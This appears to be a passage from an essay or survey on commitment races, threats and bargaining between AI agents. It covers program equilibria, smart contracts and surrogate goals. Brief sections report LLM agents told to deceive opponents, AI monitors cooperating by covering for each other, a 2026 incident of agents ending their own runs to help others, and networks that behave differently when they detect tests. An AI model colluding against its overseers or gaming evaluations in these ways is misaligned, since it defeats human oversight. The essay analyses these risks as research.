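The threshold rises with the severity of the threat. If the harm were 100 instead of 10, refusal would be the better policy only if *r* was above 97%. If the harm were 4, *r* would only have to be above 25%. An updateless agent may therefore adopt a policy of giving in to the most severe threats, though it still chooses that policy without considering which threat it has received.

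Mistaken predictions also weaken the case for refusal. Suppose the threateners who would spare a refuser can tell refusers from yielding targets only 90% of the time, and still carry out any threat they make. They would then threaten some refusers by mistake and leave some yielding targets alone. Refusal is then the better policy only if *r* is above about 80%. If these threateners were right less than about 77% of the time, giving in would be better for the target even if every threatener wanted to avoid refusers.

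The policy is hardest to defend when it fails to deter a threat. If predictions are perfect and *r* is 0.8, a known refuser that receives a threat knows it faces one of the 20% who threaten everyone. Giving in would save it 7, and refusing will deter nobody. An updateless target refuses anyway, for the same reason that it pays after heads. Parfit would call that act irrational, but if the target made an exception here, the other 80% would predict it and know that a sincere threat works.

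### When both sides fix their policies

The calculation takes *r* as given, but threateners can choose their policies too. Suppose a threatener gains 3 if the target gives in and loses 2 if it carries out the threat. The table lists the target's payoff first.

| | Threatener threatens everyone | Threatener threatens only those who give in |
|---|---|---|
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Target gives in | −3, 3 | −3, 3 |

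If the target's policy is to refuse and the threatener learns this before settling its own, the threatener leaves it alone. If the threatener has already settled on threatening everyone, a target that adapts to this gives in. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and each side prefers the one in which the other adapts. If neither adapts, the threatener carries out its threat and they get the worst outcome in the table. Each agent therefore has the same reason to fix its policy before learning about the other's as a driver has to throw out the steering wheel first.

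Each side may also have good reason to think that the other will adapt. The target should fix a policy of refusal if it thinks that *r*, the share of threateners that will respect the policy, is above 70%. For the threatener, suppose that some targets always refuse, while the rest give in only to a threatener that they know will threaten everyone. If *y* is the share that adapt, threatening everyone is worth 3*y* − 2(1 − *y*), or 5*y* − 2. This beats leaving refusers alone, which is worth 0, if *y* is above 40%. A target that puts *r* at 80% and a threatener that puts *y* at 50% will both stand firm when they meet, even though neither has miscalculated.

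Philosophers noticed a version of this problem long before anyone wrote about commitment races. Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) discusses a rule under which each player chooses as if it moved first and the other then gave the best response. If both drivers in Chicken follow this rule, each drives straight, expecting the other to swerve, and they crash.

Gibbard traces the mistake to confusing two readings of one sentence. "If I'm going to drive straight, he expects me to" may be true of a driver whom others predict well. It doesn't follow that if the driver were to go straight, the other driver would have expected it and swerved. Gibbard compares the driver to someone good at arithmetic who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a test. He is right to think that whatever total he arrives at will be correct, but he can't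 make the total $130 by marking $130.

An updateless agent can rely on the stronger claim when it faces an accurate predictor, because the predictor would have responded differently to a different policy, but not when the other agent has also fixed its policy without looking at the first agent's. DiGiovanni concludes that two updateless agents, each avoiding any dependence on the other's demand, are basically back to playing simultaneous Chicken. If each driver starts out confident that the other will swerve, and neither lets anything they learn about the other affect their choice, they crash.

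### Does updatelessness end the race?

Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent need not be afraid to learn. In his view, it responds to each piece of information as its past self would have wanted. If an updateless driver learns that the other driver has thrown away the steering wheel, it still doesn't have to swerve, so it has no need to commit before looking. Only a perverse agent would punish it for knowing something, and that agent would lose by doing so.

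Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but it must decide in advance whether its actions should depend on what it learns. A driver whose choice depends on what the other driver does can avoid a crash, but the other driver can exploit this. Ignoring the other driver prevents that exploitation but risks a crash. Soto argues that no rule settles this for all agents regardless of their beliefs, because the right choice depends on which opponents an agent expects to meet. The agent has to form at least some of those expectations before it can safely let its policy depend on them.

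Those initial expectations are the agent's prior beliefs, or priors. Two updateless agents with different priors can choose policies that clash, even if each policy is the best one given its agent's priors. An agent that expects mostly timid opponents may commit to aggression and never take in the evidence that would have changed its mind. Soto quotes the decision theorist Abram Demski, who calls the meeting of two such agents "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

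Critics of Soto's essay proposed that agents treat choosing a decision theory as a move in the game. In one proposal for Chicken, each side's program first looks for a joint policy that both regard as best for the pair, such as tossing a coin. If that fails, each program limits the other side to slightly less than it would get under the joint policy. The other side then gains by agreeing and has no reason to hide its reasoning or avoid learning about its opponent. If everyone designed agents this way, no agent would gain by committing early.

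The joint policy works only if the agents have compatible ideas of what is best for both. If they don't, each falls back on a policy that penalises the other for not sharing its standard, much as two bargainers with different ideas of a fair split may both refuse. Soto adds that looking for a joint policy means thinking about what the other agent will do, and an agent in a commitment race may be reluctant to start thinking about that. He accepts that agents would cooperate if they began with enough confidence that others would too, but doubts whether most of them would.

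Another critic suggested that an agent be updateless only about what it observes, and let every calculation it performs change its decisions. Thinking would then never put the agent at a disadvantage by its own standards, so it would have no reason to race to commit before thinking. The critic admitted that this gives up some possible gains. Soto replied that the distinction between calculation and observation may not be sharp, and that other agents might not give up the advantage of ignoring what they could work out. The proposal is safe if everyone adopts it, but an agent that adopts it alone could still yield to a commitment it deduced from another agent's program.

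A further difficulty is that no real agent can work out all the consequences of what it knows. As *The Commitment Races problem* points out, it therefore has to decide how much time to spend on game theory and on predicting other programs before it commits to a policy. If it becomes updateless after a few seconds of thought, it is bound by what it believed in those seconds.

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto thinks this is a good guess for problems whose difficulty stays fixed as an agent becomes smarter, such as beating a human at Go. Beating a copy of oneself at Go doesn't get easier with intelligence, and he thinks bargaining with an equally capable agent may be more like playing that copy. Both sides get better at reaching agreement, but also at finding ways to take a little more.

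An older argument by Gibbard supports the same conclusion. He imagines two robots playing a Ghanaian children's game in which one player tries to jump on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Each robot can see the other's whole program, but they can't both predict each other in time, because their jumps would then have to both match and not match. At least one must reason too slowly, however capable it is. The argument doesn't apply directly to Chicken, where both drivers can predict correctly if one dares and the other swerves. But it does show that full information about a rival isn't enough to make both sides good predictors.

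Competition might eliminate the most reckless agents. Soto compares an aggressive updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on a favourable bet, which can lead to ruin despite a high expected return. Agents that adapt to others avoid conflict and may survive longer, but others may exploit them until they have few resources left. He doesn't claim to know which effect would be stronger. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily without commitment races. If they did become strongly updateless, as people now understand the term, he would consider that bad news.

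Early commitment can also be beneficial. Suppose two groups have an even chance of ending up with nearly all the power after a period of rapid AI progress, and each would rather be sure of half than gamble on getting nearly everything. They can agree to share while neither knows who will win, but afterwards the winner has no reason to sign. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on this shared uncertainty, and that the parties may have to make them before they have had time to reflect seriously. A rule against all early commitments would prevent those deals as well as the threats. This strengthens the case for joint policies, but the groups still have to agree on the terms before either decides to bargain alone.

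### Revising a policy without giving in

An agent can also fix its policy before it has thought of an important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) is about possibilities that the agent has never considered, rather than ones it considers unlikely. For example, an AI system in a commitment race might overlook a standard of fairness that other bargainers hold and commit to a policy that clashes with it.

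In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor, which moves first but knows how she will respond. A normal predictor swerves if Alice's policy is always to dare, and dares if she would respond by swerving. A crazy predictor dares whatever her policy is. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

Let *p* be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Always daring has an expected payoff of −10*p*, and being willing to swerve has a payoff of −1, so Alice should be willing to swerve if *p* is above 1/10. The same calculation applies to refusing threats when giving in has a payoff of −1, so refusal is the better policy if more than 90% of predictors are normal.

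Suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts a policy of always daring because she expects every predictor to swerve. Then the predictor dares, and she realizes that the predictor may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her policy as if she had never had the thought. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have given to crazy predictors had she thought of them at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

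Open-mindedness differs from ordinary learning because Alice doesn't treat the predictor's daring as evidence that it is crazy. If she decides that the right prior was 50%, she swerves, because always daring had an expected payoff of −5 and swerving gives −1. If she decides that it was 5%, always daring had an expected payoff of −0.5, so she still dares, even though she can now expect a crash because a normal predictor would have swerved. An agent that simply responded to what it saw would swerve in both cases.

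A normal predictor can exploit this. It foresees that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve. It therefore dares, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by remaining closed-minded. Macé and colleagues consider a rule under which an agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would open it to this kind of exploitation. Alice would then keep daring, but at a prior of 50% her expected payoff is −5. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and maximize its expected payoff under its revised priors. They prefer to accept some exploitation.

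In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a commenter objected that changing a commitment gives up some of its value. The reply was that the agent gives up nothing in expectation, judged by the priors it now thinks it should have had. It recognises at the start that it hasn't thought of everything and defers to what it will understand later. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also supports the approach (UDT stands for updateless decision theory). It uses a version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent is asked for money repeatedly on the basis of a single coin toss. An agent that never lets the result of the toss affect its policy could keep paying indefinitely to benefit a world it knows it isn't in.

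Open-mindedness lets an agent revise commitments it made out of ignorance. If two AGIs are headed for war only because neither has thought of the other's standard of fairness, both may change course once they do. But DiGiovanni argues that the fundamental problem remains even between open-minded agents. Each can be fully aware of the other's possible demands and still want to keep its own demands from depending on the other's. Each will dare if its revised priors make it confident enough that the other will swerve.

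The approach also needs a method for setting priors over possibilities that the agent has just thought of. If Alice treated them all as equally likely, she would give crazy predictors a prior of 50% just because she could think of two types. Macé and colleagues suggest that she might instead consider what kinds of evolution or training produce her potential opponents, but they don't settle on a method. They also leave open how an agent should revise its policy when it discovers a better principle for setting priors, or when it lacks an idea in logic or mathematics rather than a fact about its opponent.

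If an agent's policy can change when it becomes aware of something, others have a reason to control what it becomes aware of. A threatener might describe a frightening possibility just to make its target reconsider, and the target might want to stop listening first. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent may even want to become closed-minded. A closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An agent that expects its rivals to read its program could therefore gain by fixing its policy before it has thought of everything that might make it want to change the policy.

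## Programs that read each other and contracts that execute themselves

An agent whose rivals can read its program may be able to read theirs too. Game theorists study this in program games, where each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then acts for the player. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that such programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

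His program compares the other program's text with its own. If the texts are identical, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects, which in this dilemma means being aggressive. With Myerson's payoffs, two players who submit this program get 30 each. If one switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the remaining copy defects and the player who switched gets at most 20. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

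The program is a conditional commitment, but it avoids the problem of the two holidaymakers whose conditions contradicted each other. Its condition concerns the other program's text, which is fixed before either program acts, so checking it always gives exactly one answer. However, an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect.

### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

The folk theorem for program games extends Tennenholtz's result. If a feasible outcome gives each player at least what that player can guarantee itself, some set of programs produces it in equilibrium. The outcome can also be an average over several outcomes, which the players choose between by a shared lottery. Each player submits a program that plays its part in the chosen outcome if the other programs are the expected ones, and otherwise punishes the player whose program differs. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023),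 in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace results of this kind to work by Adam Kalai and colleagues in 2010.

This proves that cooperation is possible, but also that much less attractive outcomes are possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 20 by defecting, so two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. So are two programs that use a shared lottery to cooperate two thirds of the time and otherwise have player 1 defect while player 2 cooperates. Player 1 then averages about 36.7 and player 2 only 20, but player 2 can't do better by switching programs.

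The choice among equilibria is more dangerous in Chicken, where a driver can guarantee itself at least 1 by swerving. Suppose A submits a program that dares unless it meets one particular program, which would swerve for it. B submits the mirror image. Each program would be in equilibrium with the partner it was written for, but neither meets that partner, so they crash and get −9 each. Two programs written to get 3 each can crash in the same way if their wording differs.

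Programmers who aim for an equal outcome can at least make the punishment milder. To stop B from daring, A's program only has to dare one time in seven against an unfamiliar program, because daring is then worth 3 to B, no more than the agreed outcome. If two such programs fail to recognize each other, they crash one time in 49. A program that claims 5 for its owner has to dare every time against an unfamiliar program, because it leaves the other driver only 1, and any milder punishment would let that driver get more.

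The folk theorem assumes that each player's program is a best response to the other's, but it doesn't explain how the players come to choose matching programs. If they submit their programs without seeing each other's, they face the original commitment game again, this time in choosing programs. If B can read A's program before writing its own, A gains by submitting first. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that when several outcomes are efficient and arguably fair, agents will need either to coordinate on one or to be flexible about which one they aim for.

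### Acting on a proof

A program could cooperate with more programs if it looked at what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies one such program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit it, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will too.

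DupocBot can cooperate with its own copy, even though each copy will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both copies cooperate". If a short enough proof of it existed, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both copies cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that this still works when the programs can search only for proofs of limited length, as long as the limit is high enough.

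CupodBot has the opposite default and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Even so, Löb's theorem applies here too, and two copies prove that they will both defect. Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot.

| | Meets a program that always cooperates | Meets a program that always defects | Meets DupocBot | Meets CupodBot |
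|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |
| CupodBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | CupodBot cooperates, DupocBot defects | Both defect |

In Chicken, the default matters even more. Consider a program that dares unless it can prove that the other driver will dare. It responds as well as possible to any program that always dares or always swerves. But if it found a proof that its own copy would dare, it would swerve, and so would the copy, which would make the proof false. So neither copy finds a proof, both dare, and they crash. Duclaux and colleagues use the same argument about a program they call AntiBot. Now consider a program that swerves unless it can prove that the other driver will swerve. It does equally well against those fixed opponents, since both programs swerve when the other driver always dares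 and dare when the other driver always swerves. But two copies of this program both swerve and get 3 each.

A program may also be unable to prove that its partner will cooperate, even when the partner will. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. This program would cooperate with DupocBot, but to verify that, DupocBot has to prove that the program's search will fail, and the proof may exceed DupocBot's length limit. Whether it does depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If the proof is too long, DupocBot defects even though the other program cooperates.

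### Acting on a simulation

A program can also run the other program to see what it does. If both always do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and they never finish. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, which DiGiovanni and Clifton build on, is a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. Two such programs always cooperate, because the last simulation in the chain cooperates and every level above copies it.

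The occasional gift makes the program slightly exploitable. With Myerson's payoffs, a player who always defects against it averages 21.5, compared with 20 without the gifts, but this is still well below the 30 from cooperating. A bigger danger is a program that can detect whether it is running in a simulation, because it could cooperate there and defect in the real game. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore prevent their programs from detecting how deep in the chain they are.

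Being able to simulate another agent isn't always an advantage. Suppose the entrant from the first market can run the incumbent's program before deciding whether to enter. The incumbent then gains by submitting a program that fights entry, because the entrant will see this and stay out, leaving the incumbent with 10 and the entrant with 0. If everyone knew that the entrant couldn't run the program, a fighting program would deter nobody, so the incumbent would submit one that accommodates, and both would get 4. The entrant does worse with the ability to simulate because it makes the incumbent's threat credible. The same ability would help a customer check that a seller's program will deliver the goods, so its value depends on whether it makes a threat or a promise credible.

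### Secrets released on condition

So far both sides have known each other's payoffs. In practice, one side often knows something the other doesn't, such as how strong its own army is. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which country 1 proposes how to divide a territory, and country 2 either accepts or goes to war.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. Country 2 wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so a strong country 2 expects 60 from war and a weak one expects 20. Country 1 can offer 60, which both types will accept, and keep 40. Or it can offer 20, which a weak opponent will accept, leaving country 1 with 80. A strong opponent will reject that offer and fight, and country 1 expects 20 from the war. The low offer is better for country 1 if it thinks the chance of a strong opponent is below two thirds. If it makes that offer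 and country 2 is strong, they fight, even though any split giving country 2 between 60 and 80 would leave neither worse off than war.

A strong country could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but in the example the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which country 1 could use for a sneak attack. So the strong country keeps them out, and the war goes ahead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each side a device that discloses that side's secrets only to an opponent with a suitable device. Country 2's device would reveal country 2's strength only if country 1's device bound country 1 to an agreed split and ruled out the sneak attack. With such devices, the folk theorem holds again, meaning that the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it would get if the others punished it without revealing their secrets.

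They also show how programs could do this by extending Oesterheld's design. Each program discloses and cooperates if the others would, and with a small probability does so regardless. If that probability is 1%, nobody can gain more than about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by submitting a different program. A shared random signal makes all the copies stop simulating at the same depth, because otherwise the number of simulations could grow exponentially. DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an ideal for future agents, since neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough for it.

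### What language models write

Until recently, people wrote all the programs in this literature by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models could read and write them. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed comments and hid the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with random strings. Models made more mistakes about strategies that involve chance.

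Newer models probably do better, but 88% accuracy would be risky in Chicken. Suppose a driver's model is right that often about whether the other program will dare, and that daring and swerving are equally likely beforehand. When the model predicts that the other program will swerve, daring is worth about 3.3 and swerving about 2.8, so the driver dares and crashes in 12% of those cases.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both agents wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each agent could study its opponent's last one and the results. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pairing ran ten times in the prisoner's dilemma and ten times in the Coin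 Game, where players on a grid can collect their own coins or take the other's, which hurts the other player more than it helps the taker.

The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents, but didn't substantially outperform them. The agents told not to deceive mostly wrote defences, and lost only a moderate amount to the others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix.

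The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies that reward cooperation and answer defection with defection, which work in a repeated game even if no player can read another's code. The experiment therefore shows that language models can write and respond to strategic programs, but it is weak evidence that they would use transparency to cooperate in a single encounter.

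### How much the programs have to see

Duclaux and colleagues worked out how each pair of eight fixed programs would play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. They found one group of equilibria in which the players always cooperate and another in which they always defect. In a third kind, both players choose at random among three programs, both cooperate 11 times in 18, and each receives an average payoff of 1.5. Every fully cooperative equilibrium includes the program DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9.

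They then simulated populations in which higher-earning programs spread. Every population ended up fully cooperative, though with a library of ten programs the figure was 97.5%. This result is encouraging for agents that can adapt over many encounters, at least when everyone does better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. It is less relevant to Chicken, where each driver prefers a different equilibrium, or to agents that commit once and can't revise their programs.

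In a further experiment, the programs received only partial information about their opponents. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When the information was about the opponent's behaviour and programs required a probability of 80%, full cooperation was impossible if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but every simulated population reached it at 48%. When programs required only 50%, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough with behavioural information, and 7% was enough if the information came from similarities in the source code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

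Duclaux and colleagues have in mind AI systems that are supposed to check each other, where cooperating means covering for one another, so they don't regard this cooperation as a good thing. Their work was partly a response to reports on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. If their results extend to such systems, developers who let agents inspect each other to prevent conflict could also help them collude against their overseers.

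### Contracts in a public order

Smart contracts already let software commit in public. They run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read, and the owner of a contract cannot control it after posting it. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, treat posting a contract as cutting branches off a game tree, which removes some of the owner's possible moves.

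In their example, B has a coin and A has a weapon that would destroy them both:

- If B gives A the coin, A can do nothing (A gets 1, B gets 0) or destroy them both.
- If B keeps the coin, A can do nothing (A gets 0, B gets 1) or destroy them both.

Without contracts, B keeps the coin, because A would never use the weapon. Suppose A posts a contract that removes its own option to do nothing if B keeps the coin. B must then hand over the coin or die, so B hands it over.

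If B can also post a contract, the result depends on who posts first. A contract can refer to contracts posted later, so if A goes first, it can commit to using the weapon if B posts any contract that lets B keep the coin. If B goes first, it can rule out giving up the coin, whatever A posts. A then gains nothing by making the threat, because it would certainly have to carry it out.

| Who can post, in order | What happens |
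|---|---|
| Nobody | B keeps the coin |
| Only A | B gives A the coin |
| Only B | B keeps the coin |
| A, then B | B gives A the coin |
| B, then A | B keeps the coin |

Landis and Schwartzbach compare the player who posts second to a British prime minister writing the letters of last resort, secret orders for submarine commanders to follow if a nuclear strike destroys the government. They imagine that an enemy can read the letters and has already given orders to strike if they call for retaliation. The prime minister must then either order retaliation and bring on the attack or forbid it and leave Britain undefended.

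A public record of who committed first prevents some clashes. If both drivers in Chicken have to post their contracts on one ledger, the second driver to post can read the first driver's contract and swerve, so they don't crash. But, as with the boomerang protocol, each driver still wants to post first.

The order isn't always neutral, either. On a blockchain, one participant decides the order of each batch of transactions. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, by Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), describes how that participant can read the others' pending transactions, simulate the results and insert its own transactions just before or after them. Similarly, an auctioneer can look at all the bids and add a fake one to raise the price. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to try to block the network so that other agents' commitments don't arrive. An agent may therefore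 gain more from influencing the order than from being fast.

Brittle programs hamper an extortionist less than a cooperator. No contract can judge what every other contract would do, but Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a threatener doesn't need one that can. It can dictate the exact text the victim has to post and check only for that text. Two strangers who want to cooperate have to arrive at matching texts without anyone dictating them.

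### Games that contracts can't change

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if adding contracts, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. For example, a game is resilient if all players have the same favourite outcome and would reach it without contracts. A fast algorithm can determine whether a two-player game is resilient when the players can see all of each other's moves. The problem is NP-hard with three players and hidden information, so a fast method that always works probably doesn't exist.

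Landis and Schwartzbach analysed two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's money until the seller delivers. In the first, the seller publishes a hash of a digital file and both sides put down a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the scheme checks the file against the hash. The buyer loses the deposit if the file matches and gets everything back if it doesn't.

Suppose the buyer values the file at 15, the price is 10 and the deposits are 2 each. The buyer gains 5 by accepting the right file, 3 by wrongly disputing it, and 0 if the seller sends the wrong one. A seller who posts a contract first can threaten to send the wrong file unless the buyer posts a contract to dispute the right one. The buyer complies, because 3 is better than 0. The seller gets 10 whether or not the buyer disputes, so this attack works only if we assume, as Landis and Schwartzbach do, that the seller will harm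 the buyer when doing so costs the seller nothing. The buyer must also be able to post a contract, because otherwise the buyer would accept the right file once it arrived.

The second scheme is resilient. It replaces the hash with an arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes, and both sides risk losing a deposit if a dispute reaches the arbiter. Provoking a false dispute might now cost the seller money, so the seller has no reason to do it.

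Taking contracts away from some players never makes a resilient game vulnerable. Adding contracts can make a vulnerable game resilient, but only if the players post them early enough. In one example with three players, the first threatens the second, and the threat depends on what the third will do. If the third player posts its contract before the other two, it can commit to act differently and spoil the threat. If it posts last, it will do whatever suits it best at that point, so the threat works.

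### What a neural network can prove about itself

DupocBot is a few lines of code, while a modern AI system is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a huge list of numbers called weights. Publishing the weights doesn't make them readable. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that one agent can't usefully take another's weights as input, because there are too many of them and they have no clear structure. Duclaux and colleagues hope that researchers who study how networks compute internally will find features that other agents can reason about, but they admit that a large gap remains between their toy programs and language models.

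Lin and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, and DupocBot needs only those. In practice, though, nobody can yet write a short proof that a large network will carry out a threat or keep a promise. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubt that agents from different developers will understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

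Another agent could still run the published weights and observe their output. To predict a decision, it would need the exact input the network will receive and any other software that shapes the output. It would also have to know that the owner will use those weights to make the decision.

Cryptography can help with that last point by proving that a particular output came from particular weights. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such proofs were feasible for networks the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, but made the networks 10 to 20 times slower to run. Today's leading models are far larger. Tamper-resistant hardware that certifies which weights it is running might need less computation, but everyone would have to trust its manufacturer. Neither method can be used to predict how the weights will behave in a new situation.

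Showing the weights to a rival may also reveal secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what their commitments imply. If a copy tries to pass on anything that another agent has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

A record of past tests is easier to produce but proves less. Duclaux and colleagues show that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so commitments add nothing. Tests have this weakness because a network can behave differently on test inputs than elsewhere. A test record is therefore informative only if the network can't distinguish tests from real use. Suppose an incumbent's network has fought entrants in a thousand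 simulations. If it can recognize a simulation, where fighting costs nothing, an entrant has learned little about what the network will do in a real market.

Agents could avoid the problem by having a network write a short program that acts for them. Lin and colleagues do this with language models, which repeatedly rewrite their programs in response to the other side's code, and report success in simple coordination games and a foraging task. The program is readable, as Tennenholtz's theory requires, but its owner still has to prove that the program, rather than the network or a person, will make the decision.

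The incumbent can make its threat credible by depositing more than 3 in a smart contract that automatically takes the money if the incumbent accommodates. The entrant can then check the threat without understanding the network, by reading the contract and confirming that the contract can detect accommodation. This works only if whoever controls the network cares about the money.

The environment can also enforce an agreement directly. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) has each agent propose its next action and then accept or reject the combined plan. If all accept, the environment makes them carry it out, and otherwise they act freely. No agent has to reveal its strategy or code. The paper proves that mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and in its experiments the agents learned to cooperate more than those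 trained with several other methods. Since a plan is binding only if every agent accepts it, no agent can use this mechanism alone to commit to a threat. However, an agent can still reject a reasonable plan in the hope of a better one.

Most existing systems rely on monitoring and penalties because proofs are expensive. According to Sun and colleagues, this approach fails when a single breach can bring an enormous gain, and they cite one incident in which $20 million was lost.

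## Giving an agent a harmless goal for others to threaten

Even when two agents can read each other's programs, one may refuse a threat that the other has committed to carrying out. Surrogate goals are meant to make that outcome less harmful. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that others can threaten something harmless instead of what that person cares about. Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name a year later in the first published account, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

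In Baumann's example, a woman who fears death threats comes to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. She hopes that extortionists will threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening her life. If she refuses and an extortionist carries out the threat, the only result is a useless ball of metal. Baumann doubted that people could change their own goals like this, but thought it more realistic for advanced AI systems.

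### A rival with $100 to spend

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example, in which a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. An AI agent makes such decisions for Bob, and he builds it to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending it on the adverts. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead.

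Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $150 and earn the rival $150, and the adverts would cost him $400. Suppose also the rival has bound itself to carry out whichever threat it makes. The table lists the rival's payoff first.

| | Without the surrogate goal, rival threatens adverts | With the surrogate goal, rival threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | 150, −150 | 150, −150 |
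| Agent refuses | −100, −400 | −100, 0 |

The agent itself counts the burnt $100 as a loss of $400, so it faces the same choice in both columns. If it were certain that the rival would follow through, it would give in to either threat. But it may have doubts, or it may follow a policy of refusing some of the time. Suppose it gives in 60% of the time. The rival then expects

0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 100 = 50

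from either threat, so it loses nothing by switching. Bob expects to lose 250 if the rival threatens adverts, but only 90 if it threatens to burn money. The whole difference comes from the cases in which the agent refuses.

Bob loses the market just as often. Baumann says that a surrogate goal doesn't stop extortionists from gaining resources, and suggests combining it with other defences.

A policy of refusing every threat would protect Bob's market, but it would also take away the 50 the rival expected, so the rival would have a reason to resist the policy or to commit before Bob can adopt it. A surrogate goal gives the rival no such reason. With a surrogate goal, Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong the rival's position is, as he would if he wanted to pay it a fixed sum to leave him alone. Oesterheld and colleagues count both points in favour of surrogate goals. They class surrogate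 goals as a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off no matter how the original game would have been played.

### What has to match

The rival switches to threatening to burn money only if burning it would cost no more than the adverts. If burning $100 also embarrassed the rival in front of its shareholders, raising the total cost to $120, the threat to burn it would be worth 42 instead of 50, and the rival would stick with adverts. If the adverts would win the rival some customers, their real cost is less than $100, so the matching threat is to burn a smaller sum. If the adverts would more than pay for themselves, "leave or we advertise" is only a warning, which no surrogate goal can deflect.

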